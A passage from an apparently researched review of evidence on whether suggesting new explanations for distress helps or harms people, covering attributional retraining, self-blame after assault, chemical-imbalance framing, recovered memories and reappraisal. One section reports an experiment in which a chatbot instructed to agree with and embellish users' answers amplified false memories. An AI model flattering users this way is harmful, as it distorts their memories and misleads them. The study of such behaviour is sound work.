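The disguise may also have contributed to the effect. Nobody asked these students to defend their explanation or implied that they had a problem that needed correcting. Wilson and colleagues later warned that students might feel labelled as underachievers if teachers kept reminding them why they could be doing better. An assistant that asks "Could there be another reason?" makes its purpose obvious, and a user can take offence or argue back.

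Listing reasons looks more like questioning, since the students had to come up with the causes themselves. But they were asked "Why do some students' grades improve?", which assumes that some do. The experiment gives no evidence about the effect of asking an open question such as "Why do you think your grades are low?", which a student could answer by saying that they are not clever enough, because nobody was asked one.

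### Later trials at universities

Other researchers adopted the method, which became known as attributional retraining. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2002, they knew of about ten further experiments with college students and were struck by how consistently a single session had raised performance. Some experiments measured scores on a laboratory test, and others measured grades over a whole semester.

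Some retraining experiments also showed hints of harm. In one, retraining lowered the test scores of students who then watched a dull, ineffective lecture, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help when the teaching is bad. A second experiment by the same team found no such effect, and Wilson and colleagues thought the harm was probably a fluke. In another study, Black students who seldom worried got slightly lower grades after retraining, while Black students who worried a lot got higher grades, as did white students regardless of how much they worried. Each condition had only six Black students, so this too could be chance. Still, people who are coping well with their current explanation could plausibly lose something by changing it.

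Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their treatment was meant for people who have the ability to succeed. Most struggling college students do, because colleges select their students, so a hopeful explanation of a bad grade is usually true. Someone who lacks the ability might only persist longer at a task they are bound to fail. The people who write to an assistant haven't been selected for ability in this way.

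Later versions were not disguised. *Attribution-based motivation treatment efficacy in an online learning environment* (Hamm, Perry and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial described here, with 806 first-year students at a Canadian university. A computer assigned 577 of them to attributional retraining and 229 to a lesson on managing stress. In the hour-long retraining, students rated the causes of their own past failures, then watched a 15-minute presentation on attribution theory, including the claim that students who blame controllable causes, such as poor study strategy, tend to improve. They then summarised the presentation and wrote about how they could apply it in their own lives.

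Five months later, retraining had a detectable benefit only for students who rarely connected new material to what they already knew, whom Hamm and colleagues call low elaborators. The 98 who had retraining averaged 77.4% on the final test, against 72.6% for the 28 who had the stress lesson. This difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.035), which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. A regression on the whole sample gave stronger support (p = 0.008, also one-tailed).

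Unlike Wilson and Linville, Hamm and colleagues could show that students' explanations changed. Four months after retraining, low elaborators put a third of a standard deviation less weight on uncontrollable causes. Students who put less weight on these causes felt more in control, and those who felt more in control reported more hope and pride and less shame and helplessness. Hamm and colleagues read this as a chain that runs from explanations through feelings to grades. But students reported their explanations, sense of control and emotions in the same questionnaire in March, so the order of those steps comes from the theory rather than the data. A student who felt hopeful for some other reason might have been less inclined to blame bad luck.

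The result most relevant to distress is in a footnote. Among students who had been very stressed in November, those who took the stress lesson were less stressed in March than those who had retraining, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Retraining, the lesson about causes, did more for some students' grades than the stress lesson, which was about coping. There was no untreated group, so retraining may also have relieved some stress, though less than the stress lesson did.

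The two programmes also offered students different explanations. Wilson and colleagues summed up the message of the original videos as "not your fault", while Hamm and colleagues encouraged students to blame their own effort and strategy instead of the teaching or the difficulty of the test. That advice is reasonable for most first-year students but would be terrible for a user whose manager really did force them out.

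### Practising other explanations

Cognitive therapists take a more open approach called *cognitive restructuring*, in which they help a patient spot a negative belief, look for other explanations of the event behind it, and weigh them against each other. This is much closer to what an assistant would do for the job-loss user than showing them a video. *Learning training as a cognitive restructuring intervention* (Norbury, Dercon and colleagues, 2025) tested a brief version online with 200 adults in the UK, and then with another 164. In the two samples, 32% and 27% scored above the usual cut-off for clinically significant depressed mood.

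Participants who received the exercise worked through interactive worksheets. They read about how interpretations affect mood, sorted explanations of the same event into helpful and unhelpful ones, and practised coming up with alternative explanations for recent events in their own lives. A control group did emotion-focused therapy worksheets of similar length that did not mention interpretations.

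Before and after the exercise, everyone imagined themselves in 32 situations, half good and half bad, and chose the most likely of four explanations for each. Those who did the exercise became less likely than the control group to blame themselves for the bad events. The estimated effect was −0.48 in the first study (with a 90% chance of lying between −0.70 and −0.26) and −0.32 in the second (−0.57 to −0.06). These figures are on a statistical model's scale, so they can't be read as percentages or as a number of changed answers.

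The second study also shows that this measure changes easily. Some participants instead learned by trial and error which explanations a hypothetical person in a particular mood would choose. This task did not ask them to reconsider anything about their own lives, but it lowered self-blame by an estimated 0.51, at least as much as the restructuring exercise did. It may have taught people to recognise kinds of explanation, and it may also have taught them which answers the researchers marked as correct. Norbury and colleagues accept that such demand effects could have influenced the results.

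The experiment took about an hour and measured only participants' choices about imaginary events. Nobody checked whether participants explained their own setbacks differently the following week, or whether depressed participants recovered. The exercise also made people more willing to take credit for good events, which Norbury and colleagues call "self-enhancing". Such explanations may be pleasant and useful without being accurate. For an assistant that cares about accuracy, reducing self-blame is an improvement only if the user was blaming themselves too much.

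### Does changed thinking cause recovery?

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), of which restructuring is a central part, helps many people with depression. Patients may recover because they stop believing bleak things about themselves. One way to check is to look at patients whose treatment involved no discussion of their beliefs.

*The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking* (2015) pooled 26 randomised trials with 2,002 patients. "Dysfunctional thinking" is broader than causal explanation and includes rigid beliefs about what a person must achieve to be worth anything. CBT reduced dysfunctional thinking by half a standard deviation more than control conditions did. In trials that compared CBT with antidepressants or other medication, the two differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Other psychotherapies did about as well as CBT, with a difference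 of 0.17 that was not statistically significant.

If patients who take antidepressants give up their bleak beliefs about as often as patients who spend weeks examining them, then the beliefs can fade without anyone questioning them. On this reading, explaining a job loss with "I'm not cut out for this" is partly a symptom of depression, like poor sleep, and goes away when the depression does.

The same numbers also fit the opposite view, that changed thinking drives recovery, whether therapy or medication changes it. Medication might first make a person's thinking less bleak, which then improves their mood. The trials in which CBT reduced dysfunctional thinking most also tended to be those in which it reduced depression most, but that would be expected under either view. Only four trials compared CBT with medication, which is too few to show that their effects on thinking are equal.

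To decide between the readings, researchers would need to measure each patient's thoughts and mood often enough to see which changes first. Norbury and colleagues note that this is difficult in ordinary trials, because therapy combines many components and researchers measure too rarely. There is some evidence that patients who use cognitive techniques more often or more skilfully improve more. But a questionnaire item about whether you can talk yourself out of gloomy thoughts partly measures whether you are still depressed. Norbury and colleagues see little definitive evidence that learning to restructure beliefs is a key driver of recovery from low mood.

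Both readings may well be right, and low mood and bleak explanations may sustain each other. The job-loss user might then benefit from re-examining what happened in March, and also from treatment, better sleep or a new job, any of which could weaken the explanation even if nobody discussed it. An assistant has good reason to ask whether the firm let other people go, because the answer bears on whether the user's account is true. It has much weaker grounds for telling them that they will feel better once they see things differently.

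## Which explanations make suffering worse?

An average effect, like the 0.10 for pessimistic explanations, can hide large differences between beliefs. Researchers have looked closely at two beliefs that people often bring to a helper: "it was my fault", after somebody has harmed them, and "my brain is broken", when they are depressed. They have also studied explanations that helpers supplied, some of which may have split families over things that never happened.

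### Blaming yourself after being harmed

Some psychologists have thought that self-blame could help people, though it seems an obvious thing to talk a person out of. The reasoning is that someone who caused their own accident may be able to avoid the next one. Glinder and Compas (1999) trace the idea to a 1977 study in which accident victims who blamed themselves tended to adjust better over the following months.

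Janoff-Bulman (1979) proposed that the effect of self-blame depends on what people blame about themselves. *Behavioural self-blame* targets something the person did, such as walking home alone. *Characterological self-blame* targets the kind of person they are, as in "I'm too trusting, so people hurt me." Both explanations are internal, but behaviour is usually easier to change than character. Janoff-Bulman therefore expected that blaming their character would make people feel helpless, while blaming their behaviour would give them some sense of control.

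*Self-blame and depressive symptoms* (1981), an early study of 87 female undergraduates, fitted this well. Students who blamed their character had more depressive symptoms, while those who blamed their behaviour had fewer. Students who had been through more bad events in the past year also blamed their character more. Blaming your character is a fairly sensible inference if you are the only thing your misfortunes have in common, though a run of bad luck would look the same.

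Later studies had mixed results on whether blaming behaviour helps. *An experimental examination of alcohol consumption, alcohol expectancy, and self-blame* cites several in which rape survivors who blamed their behaviour rather than their character coped better, and others in which survivors who blamed either one coped worse. Many survivors blame both, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Janoff-Bulman's theory should fit heart patients well, because they can lower their risk by changing how they live. But in one study described in *Self-blame Attributions of Patients*, those who blamed their behaviour were more anxious 12 weeks later, even after accounting for their initial anxiety.

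The evidence against blaming one's character is more consistent. *Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Victims of Sexual Assault With Pre-assault Substance Consumption* describes a longitudinal study of sexual assault survivors that measured both kinds of blame. Assaults involving alcohol predicted worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only through survivors' blame of their own character. *Linking alcohol-involved sexual assault to negative emotional outcomes* reports that an earlier longitudinal study, which combined the two kinds, found no such path through self-blame. Still, distress can produce self-blame as well as result from it. Among 72 cancer patients, distress around the time of diagnosis strongly predicted how much they blamed their character.

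There is only weak evidence that an assistant would help an assault survivor by moving them from "I'm the sort of person this happens to" to "I shouldn't have gone to that party", even though behaviour is easier to change than character. Suggesting the second explanation could also confuse causing something with being to blame for it. The assault might not have happened if the survivor had stayed at home, but the attacker is still entirely responsible for it.

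### What happens when therapists question self-blame

Cognitive processing therapy (CPT), a treatment for PTSD, examines this kind of blame. The therapist and client look for inaccurate or rigid beliefs about why the trauma happened and what could have prevented it. *Treating PTSD* gives the example of a survivor who thinks the assault was their fault because they didn't fight harder. Therapists mostly use Socratic questioning, asking clients to examine the evidence themselves. The aim is a more accurate belief, such as that the survivor could not have stopped the attacker.

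Resick and colleagues (2008) split 150 people into three groups to find out which part of the treatment works. One group received the full therapy, one did only the work on beliefs, and one only wrote about the trauma. *Existing and Potential Therapies for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Persistent Post-Concussion Symptoms* reports that PTSD, depression, guilt and shame fell in all three groups, and that the group that worked only on beliefs did better than the group that only wrote. This suggests that questioning beliefs contributes something. But people who only wrote also felt less guilty, so questioning may not be the only way to weaken self-blame.

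Resick and colleagues had no untreated group, so they could not tell how much people would have improved anyway. *Randomized Control Trial of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy for PTSD* (Pearson, Kaysen and colleagues, 2019) compared an adapted version of the therapy with a six-week waiting list among 73 Native American women, and found large reductions in PTSD symptoms. It is less clear whether cognitive processing therapy (CPT) works better than other treatments. *Cognitive Processing Therapy or Relapse Prevention for comorbid Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* compared CPT with relapse prevention, which focuses on drinking, in people who had both PTSD and an alcohol use disorder. PTSD symptoms fell by 47% with CPT and by 35% with relapse prevention, but the difference was not statistically significant.

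Researchers have struggled to establish whether changes in thinking come before recovery from depression. The evidence for PTSD is better. *Changes in cognitive processes and coping strategies precede changes in symptoms* (Wiedemann, Janecka and colleagues, 2023) followed 217 patients session by session through a related therapy. Patients' negative interpretations of the trauma tended to improve before their symptoms did. But so did several other things, including their flashbacks and the precautions they took to feel safe, so the timing doesn't show that beliefs in particular were the cause. Among sexual assault survivors, reduced self-blame has the most consistent support as a route to recovery, according to a review of 14 studies cited in *Examining Trauma Cognitions as a Mechanism of the BRITE Intervention*.

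This is probably the best evidence that questioning a person's explanation can relieve their suffering. But trained therapists spent hours with each client, so an assistant replying to a single message should expect a much smaller effect. The therapists were also questioning a belief that is nearly always false, since people who are assaulted are not to blame for it. An explanation like "I lost my job because I'm not cut out for it" is true much more often.

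### "My brain is broken"

People sometimes tell a depressed friend, "It's a chemical imbalance, so it's not your fault." To test the effects of this explanation, Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014) gave a sham medical test to students who were or had been depressed (*Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*).

The blog post *Hopeless Excuses* quotes the procedure of an experiment on students. An assistant in a lab coat swabbed each student's cheek and took the sample away for what he called a "Rapid Depression Test". Ten minutes later he came back with a bar graph. In one randomly chosen group, the graph showed very low serotonin, and students were told that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. The other students saw normal levels of everything and were told that it had not.

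*What's wrong with believing in the chemical imbalance theory of depression?* (2014) reports that students who were told they had a chemical imbalance blamed themselves as much as the comparison group did. They were also more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could improve a bad mood, and they rated medication as more credible and effective than psychotherapy. The comparison group's expectations of the two treatments did not differ significantly. Kemp and colleagues measured beliefs a few minutes after students got this news, and did not test whether anyone stayed depressed longer.

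Loughman and Haslam (2018) found a similar effect in a wider set of experiments on attitudes towards people with mental disorders, which they pooled in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*. Explanations based on the brain raised pessimism about recovery by 0.32 standard deviations and did not significantly reduce blame. An earlier meta-analysis of biological explanations, including genetic ones, did find less blame. Salenius, however, gave 122 Finnish adults different explanations of depression and found no significant difference in their pessimism or choice of treatment.

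The "chemical imbalance" explanation is also wrong, at least in its simple form. Philip Cowen, a professor of psychopharmacology at Oxford, told Science Feedback that mental health professionals do not accept that a deficit in a single neurotransmitter can cause depression. Yet many people learn the explanation from professionals. Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do "chemical imbalance" beliefs come from?*, surveyed 1,219 US college students who had heard it. Those who had heard it from a healthcare provider believed it more, while hearing it in class, online or from friends made no detectable difference. The survey's categories did not include chatbots, so it is unclear whether people would trust an assistant's explanation as they would a doctor's or only as they would a website's.

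### Describing depression as a signal

Some psychologists think a better message is that depression signals a need to attend to something in a person's life. Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher tested this message on 877 US adults in *Framing Depression As a Signal Promotes Positive Impacts on Offset Efficacy* (2022), and published the full trial in 2023. The participants believed they had been depressed at some point but had received little treatment. They imagined being depressed now and seeing a psychologist online, then watched videos in which the psychologist described depression either as a disease like cancer or diabetes or as a signal.

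Kneeland and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of calling depression biological from the effect of calling it a malfunction. *New study shows the "chemical imbalance" theory of depression may hinder patient* (Petrova, 2026) describes their three experiments, with 296, 279 and 148 adults. In the first, everyone read that a brain scan of Alex, a fictional woman with depression, showed an overactive amygdala, a region that processes emotion. Half read that Alex's doctor said the amygdala was malfunctioning, and the rest read that he said it was doing its job by signalling that her needs were not being met.

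| Experiment | Self-blame | Hope | Choice of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues: chemical imbalance, compared with no imbalance | No reduction | Lower | Medication seemed better than therapy |
| Schroder and colleagues: signal, compared with disease | No difference in responsibility; slightly less self-stigma | Mixed results | No difference in attitudes to seeking treatment |
| Kneeland and colleagues: signal, compared with malfunction | More blame of Alex | Higher | Medication seemed less necessary |

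The benefit in Schroder's trial was small. Self-stigma, which includes avoiding people because of one's mental illness, differed by 0.15 standard deviations. Schroder and colleagues also reported that the signal message made people more confident that they could reduce their symptoms. But *The impact of framing depression as a functional signal*, a psychiatrist's critique, points out that this result was significant only for the positively worded questions. The trial found no difference in responsibility, perhaps because, as Dolan (2024) notes in *The surprising psychological benefits of framing depression as a functional signal*, both sets of videos told people that depression was not their fault.

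In Kneeland's experiments, both doctors gave a biological cause, so biology alone cannot explain why one group was more hopeful. Much of the harm seems to come from the idea that something is broken. But people who read the signal message also held Alex more responsible for her depression. If you see your sadness as a signal to fix your life, you may blame yourself for not having fixed it.

The signal explanation, like the chemical imbalance explanation, is false for some people. The psychiatrist objects that chronic, disabling depression usually serves no useful function. One reader, who had bipolar disorder and whose life was otherwise going well, replied that the disease model had helped more with recent bouts of low mood. If an assistant had told that reader that feeling low meant something in their life needed attention, they might have spent weeks looking for a problem that didn't exist.

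### Explanations that come from the helper

A new explanation can also change what people remember. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* reviews an experiment in which researchers gave people false genetic test results. Those told that they carried a gene for depression recalled more symptoms of depression than those told that they didn't. The difference remained after they watched an educational video (13.9 against 11.1 points on a 63-point questionnaire). Someone who accepts a new explanation of their suffering may therefore remember more that supports it, and take those memories as confirmation.

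From the 1980s, some therapists told clients that their problems might come from childhood abuse they had *repressed*, meaning that the mind had stored the memory but made it inaccessible. *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* (Patihis and Pendergrast, 2019) surveyed 2,326 US adults. Of the 1,082 who had had therapy or counselling, about a fifth said that a therapist had raised the possibility of repressed abuse.

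Of the 217 people whose therapist had raised the possibility of repressed memories of abuse, 101 (46.5%) recalled abuse in therapy that they had not known about before. Of the 833 who said their therapist had not raised it, 19 (2.3%) did. Altogether, 122 people reported recovering such memories. Fifty-two of them cut off contact with relatives as a result, and 27 of those never resumed it. In *Reports of recovered memories in therapy in undergraduate students*, Patihis, Wood and colleagues surveyed a further 576 people. Among the 188 who had attended therapy, 8% reported recovering memories of abuse, and 60% of those had cut off contact with someone.

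These figures don't establish that the memories were false, because nobody checked them against other evidence. They also don't show that the therapist's suggestion came first. A client who described nightmares about an uncle might have led the therapist to ask about abuse. Even the breaks with family are ambiguous, since leaving a parent who really was abusive may be the safest choice.

Psychologists still disagree about whether repression happens. Its defenders can point to the main US diagnostic manual, which recognises a form of amnesia for traumatic events. Sceptics reply that people usually remember trauma well, and that experimenters have planted false memories of whole events, such as getting lost in a shopping centre as a child. One review that Patihis and Pendergrast cite estimates that this works on about 15% of participants, and another estimates 30%. *False Memories and True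 Memories of Childhood Trauma* criticises Patihis and Pendergrast's survey, citing research on adults with documented childhood maltreatment and warning against reading too much into answers from an online panel. Patihis and Pendergrast responded that they had found little sign that their sample was unrepresentative.

An assistant can recognize the risk without settling this dispute. If a user asks why they have always felt anxious and the assistant replies that "people often block out childhood trauma", the user cannot disprove this hypothesis, because it predicts that they won't remember any abuse. Many users will already find it plausible, since 78% of people in surveys reviewed by Anderson (2025) agreed that the mind can repress traumatic memories.

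### Chatbots and false memories

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* that a chatbot can distort memory too. They had 200 people watch a silent video of an armed robbery, then split them into four groups. Three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera near where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had come on foot.

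Some people answered these questions in a written survey, and others answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. The last group talked to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said there had been a camera, the chatbot told them they were right, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised their attention to detail. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people later accepted.

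| Type of questioning | Immediately afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that asked and agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Results for the chatbot that only asked questions did not differ significantly from those for the survey, so talking to a machine probably wasn't the main problem. Agreement and elaboration appear to have caused most of the extra errors. After a week, the gap in errors between people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot and people who had not been questioned shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, but only because the unquestioned group made more mistakes. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot also remained more confident in their false memories.

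These memories concerned minor details of a stranger's crime, and people may be harder to mislead about their own lives. Still, the results are a reason to avoid *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A user might guess that their mother had favoured their brother, and a sycophantic assistant might describe how that must have felt at birthdays. This is more dangerous if the user's account is delusional. Some questions are also risky, because even the survey in the experiment misled people. "How did your father make you feel worthless?" presupposes that he did, while "What was it like at home?" lets the user describe a happy childhood.

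Users may later forget that an explanation came from the assistant. Psychologists explain many false memories as failures of *source monitoring*, in which a person remembers a detail but not whether they saw it, imagined it or heard it from someone else. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember which work they created with AI. A user who accepted an assistant's theory about their childhood might tell a therapist a year later that they had always known it.

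### When somebody else really is to blame

Suppose a woman writes, "My husband hits me because he wants to control me," and she is right. An assistant that has learned to soften bleak explanations might ask whether he has been under stress lately. This replaces a stable cause with an unstable one, as Wilson and Linville did for students who had good reason to be hopeful. But if she comes to think that the violence will stop when her husband's workload drops, she may stay and wait.

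An assistant might also ask what happened just before he hit her, in order to understand the danger, but she could easily hear this as asking what she did to provoke him. *Childhood Maltreatment and Revictimization*, a review, reports that people who blame their own character and behaviour are more likely to become victims again. It also warns that self-blame may only be a symptom of depression or PTSD, with no effect of its own. No experiment seems to have tested what happens when a helper questions a correct account of abuse, and it would be hard to run one ethically. The main reason not to question her account is therefore that she could be badly injured if she is right and the assistant talks her out of it.

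The research on recovered memories gives no reason to doubt her, because nobody suggested this account to her and she is describing what is happening in her own home. An assistant that treated every report of abuse as a possible false memory would fail the many people who have always remembered being abused. A helper who invites people facing racial discrimination to see it as something milder risks failing them in a similar way.

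Even here, the assistant need not accept everything she might conclude. A CPT therapist would leave alone the belief that an attacker was responsible, but would question "because this happened, I can't trust anyone", since it applies what is true of one person to everybody else. The assistant also doesn't have to decide whether her husband is hitting her to control her or for some other reason before it asks whether she is safe tonight.

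### What makes an explanation harmful

A false explanation can do harm even if it comforts people, because they act on it. Someone might cut off a father they wrongly blame, or wait for a violent husband to calm down. True explanations can do harm too. A driver who caused a fatal crash by texting is right to think it was their fault, and an assistant that says otherwise is lying. But the driver may go too far by concluding that they deserve no help or can never be trusted again. An assistant can question those conclusions without disputing that the driver caused the crash.

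How permanent the cause seems also matters, though less simply than Janoff-Bulman thought. *Perceived modifiability of self-blame attributions for negative life events*, a thesis on 62 people who had recently been through something bad, found that they often saw their character as changeable, as well as their behaviour. People who thought the cause could change were less depressed and felt better able to cope. However, *Self blame attributes and unique vulnerability predictors post rape*, which had only 36 subjects, suggests that changeability may not adequately explain why self-blame goes with poor adjustment. The reader with bipolar disorder blamed their chemistry and took comfort in knowing that it would shift, so even a biological cause can seem temporary. But for the woman with the violent husband, believing that he will change may be the most dangerous part of an explanation.

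Explanations also affect what people do next. Dolan (2026) describes research in which people who attributed their depression or anxiety to a chemical imbalance took antidepressants for much longer than people who saw it as a reaction to life events. They also tried to stop less often, even when their symptoms were mild. The belief may have kept them on the medication, or taking it for years may have strengthened the belief. Staying on medication is a good decision for some people and unnecessary for others. If a user says "my brain is broken", an assistant could ask what they have decided to do, or given up trying, because of that belief.

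## When does another person's reinterpretation help, and when does it hurt?

A person can reappraise a bad event, or come to see it differently, without changing their mind about its cause. Someone who lost a job because their work was poor might decide that they are better off without that job. Finding a new cause, as the students in attributional retraining did, is only one form of reappraisal.

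*Reappraisal Reconsidered* (Ford and Troy, 2019) reports that researchers publish thousands of articles on reappraisal every year. Most of this research studies people who reinterpret their own situations. It can inform how an assistant suggests a new interpretation to a user, but the suggestion may also offend the user or fail to convince them.

### What reappraisal changes

The psychologist James Gross's *process model* sorts the ways people manage their emotions by when each one acts. *Emotion Regulation in Close Relationships* lists the model's stages. The examples here involve a hypothetical employee who dreads a performance review.

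| Stage | What the employee might do |
|---|---|
| Situation selection | Call in sick and miss the review |
| Situation modification | Ask the manager to send the main points in advance |
| Attentional deployment | Think about the weekend while the manager talks |
| Cognitive change | See the review as a chance to ask for training |
| Response modulation | Feel nervous but hide it |

Reappraisal is a form of cognitive change that works before the emotion has fully developed. It does not change the situation itself, so the employee who sees the review as an opportunity will still get the same review.

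### How well it works on average

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of different ways to manage emotions. Cognitive change, which includes reinterpreting a bad event, improved people's emotional outcomes by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who use it do better than the average person who doesn't. Attentional deployment, or directing one's attention, had no overall effect, though one form of it, distraction, had an effect of 0.27. Reinterpretation therefore worked slightly better than distraction on average.

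The effect also depended on the form of reappraisal. Taking a different perspective had an effect size of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for reinterpreting the event and 0.23 for reinterpreting one's own emotional reaction. An assistant that suggests another reason for a job loss is offering a reinterpretation of the event.

These averages combine several kinds of measurement. *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, separates them and reports effects of 0.45 on the feelings people reported and 0.55 on their behaviour, but no significant effect on their bodies. A later analysis of 68 studies, *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, found some bodily effects, mostly in muscle activity, but they varied widely across measures. People who have just learned how to feel better may therefore say they do to please the researchers, though the effect on behaviour makes this unlikely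 to be the full explanation.

In the largest single test, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions looked at news photos about the pandemic (*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*, 2021). Researchers randomly assigned some of them to learn *reconstrual*, which means seeing the situation itself differently ("there are simple things I can do to protect my family"). Others learned *repurposing*, which means looking for something good that might come of the situation. The control groups either reflected on their thoughts and feelings or responded as they naturally would.

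Both kinds of reappraisal reduced negative emotions and increased positive ones, and neither was reliably better. In 33 of the 37 countries with more than 200 participants, people who reappraised reacted significantly less negatively to the photos, and no country showed a significant effect in the other direction. One kind, repurposing, doesn't require people to change their minds about what went wrong, so an assistant may be able to make a user feel better without questioning their explanation of the cause.

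But feelings about news photos are very different from months of low mood. *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods* tracked sadness in the daily lives of 184 students, about half of whom had major depression. It distinguishes an emotion, which is about something, from a mood, which isn't about anything in particular. The user who has "been low since I lost my job in March" may have started with sadness about the job that became a general gloom. If so, a new interpretation of the job loss would probably help them less.

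People who habitually reappraise have somewhat fewer symptoms of mental illness. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (2010) pooled 114 studies and found that this link was small to medium, while the link between rumination (going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly) and more symptoms was large. This suggests that getting stuck on a bad interpretation matters more than being good at finding new ones. But both links are correlations, and depression itself makes people ruminate.

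### Why attempts at reappraisal fail

Reappraisal can help people on average even if it makes many of them feel worse. In laboratory studies that Ford and Troy review, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried to reappraise than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried to reappraise the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale.

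To reappraise an event, a person has to think about it, which can hurt if they then can't find a better way to see it. Among people who were not very skilled at reappraisal, those who tried it more often had more symptoms of depression, while among skilled people, frequent attempts went with fewer symptoms. Ford and Troy point out that the causation could run both ways, since depression may also make it harder to find a convincing alternative.

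This could be an argument for outside help. A user who can't think of another explanation for losing their job may be able to recognise a good one when an assistant suggests it. But even a skilled helper can find little to reinterpret in some situations, and reappraisal works less well when the event is very distressing. In a study of firefighters, those who more often tried reappraisal in intense situations, where it was unlikely to succeed, had the highest risk of post-traumatic stress symptoms after traumatic events.

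Racial oppression may be another situation of this kind. Perez and Soto (2011), whose results Ford and Troy summarise, studied Latinx people in the United States and in Puerto Rico. Among those who lived as a visible minority in the United States and perceived a lot of racial oppression, more frequent reappraisal was associated with more symptoms of depression. It was associated with fewer symptoms among those who lived as part of the majority in Puerto Rico or perceived less oppression.

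This study was correlational, so it can't show that reappraisal made anyone depressed. People who were already suffering under discrimination may have tried harder to see it differently. If reappraisal did cause harm, people may have searched for a kinder interpretation, failed to find one, and ended up ruminating, or they may have found one and felt that they were denying their own experience. Ford and Troy consider both possibilities, but the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Either would be a reason for an assistant to hesitate before offering an innocent explanation to a user who says a manager passed them over because of their race. That user would also be hearing the explanation from someone else, whereas the people in the study were reinterpreting their own experiences.

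### Losing an emotion that was useful

Reappraisal can also cause trouble when it succeeds. Fear helps people avoid danger, and anger makes them less willing to put up with unfair treatment. In economic game experiments, people who used reappraisal to calm themselves accepted more unfair offers. In a game involving risk, people who used it to reduce their fear made riskier decisions. Ford and Troy also cite research suggesting that people who minimise the harm of a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay with that partner. This is some reason not to offer a milder interpretation to a woman whose husband hits her.

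Evidence conflicts on whether people who feel better do less to protect themselves. *Psychological Resilience*, a review, cites studies in which reappraisal appeared to interfere with political action during an election and with healthy behaviour during the pandemic. But people in the 87-country experiment who learned to reappraise were just as willing as the others to wash their hands and stay at home, though the experiment measured only their intentions. It may have helped that participants were told that fear and sadness are sometimes useful, and that they should decide for themselves which emotions to reduce. An assistant could say the same to a user who is angry with an employer.

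### Does it depend on whether the person can change the situation?

If emotions are useful because they make people act, reappraisal should do the most harm to people who could have acted. *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (Troy, Shallcross and Mauss, 2013) tested this idea on 170 people. All had recently been through something stressful, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*. They filled in a survey about stress and depression, and about a week later they watched three sad film clips in a laboratory. The researchers measured how well participants could reduce their sadness by thinking about the clips more positively.

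Among people whose stress was uncontrollable, such as those with a sick spouse, the ones who were better at reinterpreting their situation were less depressed. The opposite was true among people whose stress was controllable. Troy gave the example of someone who has trouble at work because of poor performance. If the trouble starts to seem less bad, that person may do less about it.

The study compared different people at roughly one time, so it can't show that their skill affected their depression. Being able to reappraise a film clip in a laboratory is also different from reappraising real events at home. *The Wisdom to Know the Difference* (Haines, Gleeson and colleagues, 2016) therefore followed 74 young adults in daily life for a week. A phone app asked them about ten times a day how much they had reappraised since the last survey and how much control they had had over what happened.

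How much people reappraised overall was not reliably related to their well-being. But people with fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress tended to reappraise more when they felt less in control, while people with more symptoms tended to reappraise more when they felt more in control. The differences were tiny. For someone with a depression score one standard deviation above average, feeling one standard deviation more in control than usual went with about one extra point of reappraisal on a scale from 0 to 100. For someone equally far below average, it went with 1.3 points less. The results for self-esteem and social anxiety were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

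Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) later repeated the daily-life study with a larger sample of 285 US adults, after first publishing their plan. *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"* reports no evidence that people were better off if they matched reappraisal to situations they couldn't control. The team included Troy, Ford and Mauss, who had helped develop the idea and had no obvious motive to discredit it.

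There is some support for the idea that reappraisal helps when people feel they have little control. *Coping Flexibility* (Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn, 2024) uses 409 daily diaries from 75 students. On unusually stressful days, students who felt they had little control were less depressed if they did more to manage their feelings. When their sense of control was near the top of the scale, doing more of this went with a more depressed mood. On ordinary days, it made no detectable difference. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and its measure combined positive reframing with humour, religion, acceptance and emotional support, so the result may have little to do with reappraisal.

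Researchers have also found little support for a similar rule, which recommends distraction for strong feelings and reappraisal for mild ones. *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance* reanalysed twelve datasets with 1,511 people and found that those who followed this pattern were neither happier nor less depressed.

The advice to accept what you can't change and act on what you can may still be sensible, but the best available test doesn't show that people who reappraise in line with it feel better. An assistant shouldn't withhold an accurate reinterpretation only because the user could do something about their problem.

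### When the new interpretation comes from someone else

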